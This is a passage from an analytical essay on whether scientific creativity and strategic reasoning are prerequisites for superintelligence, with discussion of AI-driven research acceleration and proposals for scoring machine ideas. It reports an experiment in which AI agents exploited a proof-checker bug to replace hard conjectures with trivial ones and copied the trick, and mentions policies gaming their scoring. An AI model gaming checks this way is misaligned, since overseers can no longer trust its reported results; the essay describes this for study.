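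Selection also happens within a project. Scientists may read hundreds of suggestions and test the few they already find plausible. If most of those work, their judgement deserves part of the credit. To measure the machine's contribution separately, a laboratory could test some of its top choices without letting experts reject any, alongside an equal number of ideas from people.

The Chalmers team's list of wrong predictions is therefore more informative than another success story. Molecule.one's account of its failed first run is also useful, because it shows where the chemists rescued the project. Ordinary users may provide a better estimate of how often Co-Scientist's suggestions work. Google has made the system available to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. If those researchers recorded every idea they tested, including failures, other scientists could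 calculate the success rate outside the cases that Google chose to publish.

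## The claim that both abilities are prerequisites for superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. Scientific creativity and strategic reasoning could be prerequisites for one in three different senses:

- *By definition.* A system that was worse than people at science or strategy would not count as superintelligent.
- *By development.* Machines must first learn to have new ideas and plan research, because no other route leads to superintelligence.
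- *By understanding.* People must be able to model both abilities before they can build a machine that has them.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a decathlon champion must be able to throw the javelin, but she doesn't have to learn it before the other events, and her coach doesn't have to know the physics of a throw.

### What the definition requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and see no objective way to combine these abilities into a single level of intelligence.

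A system that beat the best people in 97 of 100 fields but could not propose a hypothesis might count as superintelligent if science were a single field on the list. If sciences such as chemistry, medicine and economics were listed separately, it would fail in many more than three fields, because they all need hypotheses. The same is true of strategy, which matters in business, law and war. So both abilities are prerequisites on any reasonable list, but only because of what "superintelligence" means.

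*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group that large is roughly the size of a whole research field, which usually produces new ideas in ten years. A system that only carried out other people's ideas quickly would probably not meet this standard.

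Bostrom also names strategy and technology research among six abilities that could make an AI system extremely powerful. The others are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking and making money. Strategy would help the system pursue distant goals against opposition, and research would give it new tools. But the list describes what a superintelligence could do, and provides little information about how people would build one. Bostrom thinks a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five, so great strategic skill might develop late.

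### Must new ideas come first?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Part of their argument is definitional. Human societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that exceeds people at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. The rest is about how to build such a system:

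1. A model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot keep surprising an observer who has learned the patterns in that collection.
2. Some collection of data could in principle teach a model to be open-ended, but nobody could efficiently gather it in advance, because people seldom keep full records of how ideas develop.
3. What counts as new depends on what the system has already produced and what its observers already know. The system therefore has to collect data as it goes, as scientists do when they test hypotheses.

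In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected progress from training on ever more passive data to level off soon. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have since begun to use as much computing as the original training on text, or more. Continued progress does not refute the prediction, because models now learn partly from their own attempts. It also does not confirm the broader argument, since people or other programs still set most of those tasks.

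Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system too advanced for people to learn from would no longer be open-ended for them. Such a system could still be superintelligent. A superintelligence that people could use and oversee would therefore be open-ended for them, but not every possible superintelligence would be.

The physicist David Deutsch considers creativity even more central to intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are distinctive because they can create explanations, by guessing how the world works and criticising their guesses. He calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can understand anything that can be explained. On this view, a machine would have to be able to create explanations before it could be superintelligent. It would then already have the same kind of intelligence as a person, and a superintelligence could add only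 speed and memory.

Some machine results fit badly with this view. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without giving biologists a theory of how proteins fold, and Krenn's program designed gravitational-wave detectors that his team cannot explain. Deutsch could reply that these tasks are narrow and that general intelligence is different. This reply is hard to test, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a system has created an explanation or combined pieces of existing ones.

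A blog post by shash42 comes closest to making the developmental claim about both abilities together. It suggests that training models to do research could help produce superintelligence, whereas most people treat automated research as something that superintelligence would make possible. The post's reason is that research requires long-term planning, curiosity and learning from few examples. Reading papers would not be enough, because authors put their main findings at the beginning and leave out most of the trial and error, so a model that predicts the text learns little about how they reached their results.

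But the post recommends science as an especially good training ground, not the only one. It says that many other real-world decisions involve similar skills, and its author has little idea what the training process would look like.

Yuan and Chua (2026) make a similar case for strategic reasoning in *Situation Perception*, arguing that superintelligence depends on an ability to build and revise internal simulations of possible worlds and to act within them. They compare this with how an infant gradually learns that objects persist and that other people have minds. The comparison is good evidence that people can acquire the ability this way, but much weaker evidence that machines have no alternative.

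### Improvement without a new framework

Human researchers could also supply the new ideas. If they invented a much better learning method, the resulting system might become superintelligent even if no earlier machine had produced an original idea. The developmental claim is true only if people cannot invent such a method without creative machines, which nobody has shown.

Much of the progress in AI has come from ordinary engineering. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. They attribute this mainly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. If each change made training 5% more efficient, 23 changes would triple its efficiency.

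Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that small changes may stop helping if they all affect the same part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and machines make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training is only about twice as efficient. Any further large gain has to come from the other process, which may need a different kind of idea.

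Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Even if they can't, Genewein and colleagues think a large collective of human-level systems might become superintelligent. Millions of them, each working much faster than a person, could attempt projects that no human organisation could manage.

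This route would not require any single machine to be a genius, but it would still require both abilities to some degree, because a human-level system can plan and have ordinary new ideas. It is also unclear how much copies of one model would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members with different skills.

### How much AI research machines already do

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which makes AI research a good test of how far machines can get without new frameworks. Nearly all the available figures come from the companies themselves or from people estimating their own productivity.

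| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eight times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff when they use Claude | About four times as high | Estimates by the staff |
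| Productivity of technical workers when they use AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Estimates by workers in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run its coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. That finding is compatible with the 26% figure, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

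In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

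Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such work could make AI progress accelerate by itself, even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their calculation amounts to the following loop:

1. If research becomes 1% more productive, algorithms eventually become about 1% more efficient.
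2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, those 0.065 points add another 1%, and the loop sustains itself.

They roughly estimate that each point has actually made research about 9% more productive, based on spreading the fourfold gain estimated by Anthropic staff over 16 points of progress since February 2025. At that rate, an initial gain of 1% leads to another of about 0.6%, then one of less than 0.4%, and the effect fades.

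These numbers are too uncertain to tell whether the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. If instead the whole fourfold gain came from the latest eight points, each would be worth 19%, above the threshold. The calculation also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same.

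*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerating, and that progress can be rapid without such a loop. Anthropic's finding therefore does not rule out a self-amplifying loop. Acceleration is also not necessary for superintelligence, since steady improvement might reach it more slowly.

Which abilities the machines are improving matters more. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that models will improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly elsewhere. Ordinary engineering might then produce systems that are superb at programming and mathematics without producing one that exceeds people in virtually all intellectual work. But a system that excels at programming and mathematics might also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples,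 which could help it in almost every field.

### Research taste in the forecasts

Some forecasters expect poor research taste to hold machines back after they have mastered coding. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, machines automate coding first but remain weak at research taste, though only for a matter of months. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a lack of taste as one reason human researchers might remain a bottleneck.

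Poor research taste wastes a lot of computing power because AI experiments use so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If a good researcher's experiments succeed one time in five and a machine's succeed one time in 20, the machine needs four times as much computing power for each success.

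There is also reason to doubt that taste will remain a bottleneck. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is another of Anthropic's own measurements, and a model that makes good decisions within a project may still choose poor projects.

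In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would need either enough taste to choose its experiments or enough computing power to do without that taste. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 gave lower odds on a different question, whether effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records.

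AI systems may lack more than taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found weaknesses in how these systems carry out research as well as in how they choose ideas.

### Do people have to understand these abilities first?

In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch also argued that nobody will create an artificial general intelligence without first understanding how people create explanations. He compared expecting to build one without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if people build them tall enough.

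AlphaGo is strong evidence against this claim for strategy. Its designers had no theory that would have led them to the 37th move. Learning from data has replaced human theories in other areas too. Engineers once decided which features of an image a program should examine. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) says that deep learning succeeded largely because networks could find useful features themselves. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called the general pattern "the bitter lesson": over time, methods that use more computing power to search and learn tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

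Designers still need some understanding of search and learning. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply adding computing power to a crude search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from more efficient search. AlphaGo's makers knew a great deal about search and learning, but they did not need a model of the strategic ideas it would discover.

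A good theory cannot be strictly necessary for producing something that creates explanations, because natural selection produced people without understanding anything. Deutsch could reply that playing Go is not the same as creating explanations, but people do create them, so the example of natural selection avoids that objection. Natural selection took billions of years, however, and a good theory might still save researchers a great deal of time.

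Expertise is hard to develop without feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes research on why people develop expertise in some professions but not in others. Weather forecasters and chess masters improve because they meet similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get much poorer feedback, and experience helps them less. Scientists also get slow feedback on their choice of research questions, and a machine that was learning to choose them would have the same problem.

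People therefore need some way to recognise good research, even if they cannot say how to do it. Genewein and colleagues consider recognising it an unsolved problem for systems that exceed human ability. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop the cheating. If developers had trained the agents on the resulting scores, they would have rewarded cheating as well as mathematics.

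### Which version survives

The definitional claim survives, although a superintelligence need not reach its ideas or plans in the way people do.

The claim that machines need both abilities before they can become superintelligent holds only in a weaker form. To keep improving AI without people supplying the ideas, machines must be able to propose changes and choose which to test. But they may not first need to produce a new framework on the scale of relativity. Many small improvements might be enough, though nobody yet knows whether they would be.

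People don't strictly need to understand an ability before they can build a machine that has it. AlphaGo's designers built a machine with strategic skills that nobody had modelled, but they could always tell whether it had won. Building a machine that does creative science the same way will require a similarly reliable way to tell whether its ideas are good.

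## The research that would be needed

To train a machine to do good science, developers need a way to score its work, but nobody can reliably score most of what scientists value in an idea. Researchers will need to develop new theory, collect new records and run new tests.

### Putting the aims of science into computable form

Krenn and Champion propose a new field, the philosophy of autonomous science, which would turn aims such as understanding and curiosity into quantities that a computer can calculate. They want definitions that apply to machines as well as people, and they begin with ten subjects:

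| Subject | A question to answer |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Can a program calculate how well something understands a theory? |
| Motivation | Could rivalry or a limited lifespan drive a machine to explore? |
| Curiosity | Is curiosity more than a preference for what is hard to predict? |
| Surprise | Does scientific surprise need an element of beauty? |
| Interest | How can a program estimate whether people could understand an idea? |
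| Creativity | Can a program approximate each of Boden's three kinds? |
| Novelty | Can one measure of novelty work in every field? |
| Teaching | How can machines explain unfamiliar concepts to people? |
| The rules of science | Can machines discover better ways of doing research? |
| The role of people | How can people check discoveries they may not understand? |

Philosophy has helped with such a question in Krenn's own research. His early programs designed quantum experiments by trying sequences of optical parts. The designs worked, but their many unnecessary parts made them slow to understand. Around 2019, his team wanted a better way to learn from the designs and realised that they could not say what understanding was.

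Krenn's team found an answer in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt. In his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside it, even if she cannot say by how much. The team therefore considered a design good if people could extend it to new cases without running the program again.

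*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) describes Theseus, an algorithm that represents an experiment as dots joined by lines. Each dot is a path for photons, and each line is a possible pair of photons, one in each of the paths it joins. A line's colour shows the photons' state, such as their polarisation, and its weight determines how strongly the pair contributes to the result.

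Suppose there are four paths, a, b, c and d, and a detector at the end of each one. To find the weight of an outcome in which every detector receives one photon, a physicist looks for sets of lines that touch each dot exactly once. There are three such sets, so she multiplies the weights within each set and adds the products:

weight = w(ab) × w(cd) + w(ac) × w(bd) + w(ad) × w(bc)

If the products are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, they cancel and the outcome never happens. Theseus uses this kind of calculation to find a design:

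1. It starts with every possible line. For six paths and three colours, there are 135.
2. It adjusts the weights to bring the result close to the target, with a penalty for large weights.
3. If the match is good enough, it removes a line and adjusts the remaining weights.
4. If the match is too poor, it tries again from different starting weights, up to a fixed number of times.

The remaining graph is small and has few unnecessary parts. Repeating the adjustment after every removal is practical only because Theseus is fast. Of 81 target states, an earlier program had found 51 in 150 hours of computing. Theseus found its first 51 in less than 15 minutes and 76 within two hours.

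One of Theseus's designs solved a problem with entangled photons, whose properties remain linked when they are apart. Physicists wanted some detectors to signal when the apparatus had produced an entangled pair, but those detectors could also all click when there was no pair. In Theseus's design, this false alarm could happen in two ways with opposite weights, so the two cancelled. Krenn and colleagues could see this cancellation in the graph and extended the idea to more complex entangled states without further calculation, as de Regt's criterion requires. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) introduced an open-source successor.

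The people who found the designs easy to understand had built the program. A stronger test would give outside physicists either a pruned graph or an unpruned one, ask them to extend it to a new case by hand, and check their answers on a computer. Researchers also have no general method yet for making designs understandable, since Krenn's team still cannot explain the gravitational-wave detectors that a program designed later.

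For designs like those, Krenn and Champion suggest building a "teacher AI" that would explain a concept with diagrams, new examples and exercises. They know of no practical attempt to build one. Students' exam results could show whether it works, provided the machine doesn't set the exam. A machine that set its own exercises might teach a simple but false explanation that still gave the right answer to every one.

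### Learning taste without learning caution

Developers can train a model to judge ideas using scientists' ratings, as Bao and colleagues did with their reward model, or using later citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

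Training raised the larger version's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its citation training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, so it had learned more than which computer-science topics were popular.

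Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train another model to propose ideas. In a vote among three language models, its ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody has carried out any of these ideas, and in the Stanford experiments the machine's lead disappeared when the ideas were carried out.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, made the judge's task harder by withholding each paper's results. Their model was given only a research goal and an idea, and had to predict which of five levels of citations per year the paper fell into. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. They then used this model to train an idea generator, and the share of its ideas that counted as high-impact on their own measure rose from 31% to 52%. Training the generator only to imitate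 published ideas had lowered the share to 27%.

These models risk learning scientists' caution along with their taste. Scientists in the Bao survey gave more weight to probability than to novelty, and a model trained on their willingness to adopt ideas would do the same. Training on citations has a related problem, because some important papers attract few citations for years. A judge trained on the geology papers of the 1930s might have learned to give continental drift a low rating.

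One safeguard is to score different qualities separately. Bao and colleagues trained their model to predict three scores, for novelty, feasibility and probability, so a laboratory could reserve a tenth of its budget for ideas with high novelty and low probability. They also warn that teaching a model scientists' current taste is easier than teaching it how scientists change that taste.

Researchers could test whether a judge can do better than current taste by training one on papers and citations up to 1990, then having it rank papers that scientists had ignored by then. A good judge would rank the papers that later became important above the ones that stayed obscure. The test would mean little if the underlying language model had already been trained on text about the later successes. Citation scores could also become self-fulfilling if scientists used the judge to choose projects, because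 the projects it rated highly would attract more work and therefore more citations.

### Posing problems

Shalyt and colleagues want developers to train systems to propose questions as well as answer them. They think current training pushes models towards the consensus, whereas a new framework looks wrong to most experts at first. They therefore want systems that can hold an unpopular idea for a long time while collecting evidence for and against it. Their example is Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked against prevailing expectations for years before discovering a new class of superconductors.

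Persistence is useful only if the idea is good. Researchers could give a system several unpopular ideas in an artificial world, some true and some false, and measure whether it abandons the false ones sooner. The test needs false ideas because a system that never gave up would score well if all the ideas were true.

Programs can already pose small problems for themselves. Zahavy points out that AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, invented variations of a hard problem and learned by solving them. These variations stay within fixed rules, so they do not show that a program can find a gap in the rules.

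Research questions are harder to grade than answers. In an artificial world, one system could choose a question and another could try to answer it within a fixed budget. The question's score would be how much the answer improved predictions of experiments that neither system had seen. This would favour questions with wide consequences, but it could undervalue a question that needed more than the budget to answer.

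### Changing the language and running thought experiments

Shalyt and colleagues propose a "reverse" prover that would treat axioms as temporary, whereas a proof checker such as Lean works from fixed ones. A model would suggest a principle, and algebra software would work out its consequences and compare them with the data. If the consequences conflicted with the data, the system would change the axioms. This process is similar to Wiggins's search through possible rules. As an early step, Shalyt and colleagues cite their group's unpublished work on a program that starts from a low-energy theory and searches for high-energy theories that would reduce to it.

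An older program shows how results from such a system could be misleading. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician reportedly rediscovered prime numbers by combining and varying simple concepts. But according to Asimov Press, many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. To test a system fairly, researchers would leave out a concept that the problems require and see whether the system builds it. They would have to invent that concept themselves, since the standard ones are in a language model's training data.

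Zahavy wants systems to have a simulated world in which they can act. He thinks Google's video generator Veo shows an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. Genie, another Google model, generates scenes that respond to a user's actions, and he sees this as a step towards machine thought experiments. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences because mathematicians do not explore the physical world.

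Researchers could test Zahavy's idea by having three copies of one model learn about the same artificial world. One copy would read a description of it, another would watch recordings, and the third would control events in it. If the third copy found a hidden principle much more often than the others, the result would support his idea, provided that copy had not also seen more of the world.

The simulator could also already contain the answer. If programmers simulate a lift using Newton's laws, falling objects and an accelerating floor will look alike because the programmers set inertial and gravitational mass equal. If a simulator learns from modern video, the footage may include floating astronauts. The simulator may also have learned a shortcut that predicts ordinary scenes well but fails in unusual ones, which thought experiments are usually about.

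### Recording what does not work

Models have little text to learn from that reports the absence of an effect. Bao and colleagues found that the abstracts of about 74% of medical papers and 77% of social-science papers from 2010 to 2025 contained no claim of a null result. Suppose 20 laboratories test for an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one will get a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, a model's training data will include at most one paper supporting the effect and none of the 19 null results.

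Bao and colleagues suggest collecting laboratory notebooks, archives of repeated experiments and registered reports, which are studies that a journal accepts before the results are known. They also suggest asking experts which effects they doubt. The Chalmers yeast system has made a start by storing its failures, and the record of one failure made an experiment unnecessary.

To measure the benefit, developers could train two copies of a model, one with these records and one without. Both would estimate the probability of an effect in registered studies whose results had not yet come out. The scoring should penalize confident mistakes in either direction, because a model that always predicted no effect would otherwise score well whenever most studies found none.

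An experiment can fail even when the idea behind it is right. Nearly all of Molecule.one's first 384 reactions failed because two ingredients were incompatible, and a model trained on a database that recorded only "no product" would have learned to avoid a reaction that works. A study that is too small will also miss many real effects. Records of failed experiments therefore need to include the method, the sample size and any known fault.

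### Learning from results that take years

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with known outcomes. Kale and colleagues trained their judge on about 35,000 papers. A laboratory that started 100 projects a year would take 350 years to start that many, and the last results might take another decade. Developers therefore need ways to train models without waiting for project results.

*Historical records* provide thousands of outcomes, but only for the directions that people took, so a system that chose a neglected direction could not be scored. A model trained on these records can also benefit from hindsight. Kale and colleagues used papers from 2010 to 2024 without separating training and test papers by date, so their model could learn which topics later became fashionable. The 2025 test by Tong and colleagues is better in this respect, though a few months of citations are weak evidence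 of lasting value.

*Simulated worlds* can fit a decade of research into minutes. Krenn and Champion suggest that different policies for generating hypotheses and designing experiments could compete in such worlds, and the most successful would survive. Alternatively, researchers could keep a varied set of policies so that science does not settle on a single method. Either way, a policy may learn to exploit the scoring (Goodhart's law). Researchers should test the surviving policies in worlds built by other people, since a policy may succeed only because it suits the original designers' habits.

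*Predicting later results* gives a reward within months. A system could read everything published up to a given date and forecast the results of studies reported soon afterwards. But a system that forecasts well may not choose good experiments. If it is rightly 99% sure of a yes-or-no result, the experiment can provide at most 0.08 bits of information on average. A better reward would measure how much the result of one study improved the system's forecasts of others.

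A funding agency could check whether any of these substitutes works. It would record a trained system's ranking of proposals, fund a random selection of those its own reviewers considered about equally good, and compare the ranking with the projects' outcomes five and ten years later. Random choice matters because projects that reviewers favour may get more money and better staff, and so succeed more often whatever their merit.

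### An honest test of machine ideas

Many of the weaknesses in existing studies come from leaked answers, selective reporting or ideas that nobody carried out. A more decisive experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a field in which researchers can test an idea within weeks. Publish the questions, the budget and the standard of success.
2. Use a leading model with a known cut-off and no internet access, and search its training text for the answers.
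3. Let the model generate as many ideas as it likes, but make it choose its own best 200. Scientists contribute another 200.
4. Lodge dated copies of all the ideas with an independent body before anyone tests them.
5. Have researchers carry out all 400 without knowing who or what proposed each one.
6. Publish every result, along with the ideas that the model rejected and any abandoned runs.

If 10% of the human ideas and 20% of the machine's succeeded, testing 200 of each would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of the 400 projects took 103 hours, as the Stanford researchers' projects did, 20 people could finish them in about a year. The result would apply only to short projects in that field, and an unusual idea could still fail a strict standard of success.

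There is some evidence that registration helps. Bao and colleagues think it was one likely reason null claims were becoming more common before ChatGPT. Other reforms happened in the same years, so the effect of registration alone is unclear.

New scientific frameworks are too rare for a test that uses 200 of them. Existing models trained only on old text are too small for a fair test, but developers could preserve today's large models unchanged. Researchers would register a list of open problems now, give it to the preserved models in ten years, and compare the answers with what people had found by then. If researchers chose the problems later, the list would reveal which ones had turned out to be solvable.

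Shalyt and colleagues point out that even a failure could be informative. If a system found simple theories in artificial worlds and rediscovered old ones from clean historical text, but produced nothing comparable in modern physics, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex to find or impossible to test.

### What scale might supply

Sutton's "bitter lesson" suggests a simpler programme of building larger models, giving them more reinforcement learning and skipping most of the special research. The results on learned judgement partly support this. In one family of models that Tong and colleagues trained, accuracy rose from 61.9% for the smallest to 81.5% for the largest, and improved steadily with more data. GPT-5.4, which they did not train on the citation pairs, scored 81.6%, about one point below their best model. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 also came without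 an agreed theory of discovery.

Shalyt and colleagues reply that the bitter lesson works best where data are plentiful, whereas new frameworks in physics often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood. That is a reason to doubt that scale will produce such frameworks, but it does not settle the question. Larger models' success at predicting citations does not settle it either, because that task is very different from producing a new framework. Developers could reasonably expect scale to improve simulators, the handling of algebra and the judgement of ordinary ideas, and put less special effort into those.

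Other items would still be necessary. A larger model cannot learn from a failed experiment that nobody recorded, and repeating decades of failures in automated laboratories would be expensive. More computing power can speed up a simulated world but not a five-year drug trial, so people would still have to wait for real outcomes and collect them. They would also need registered tests with complete reporting to find out whether scale had worked. If it had, machines would produce more designs that people cannot explain, and research on understanding and teaching would become more urgent.
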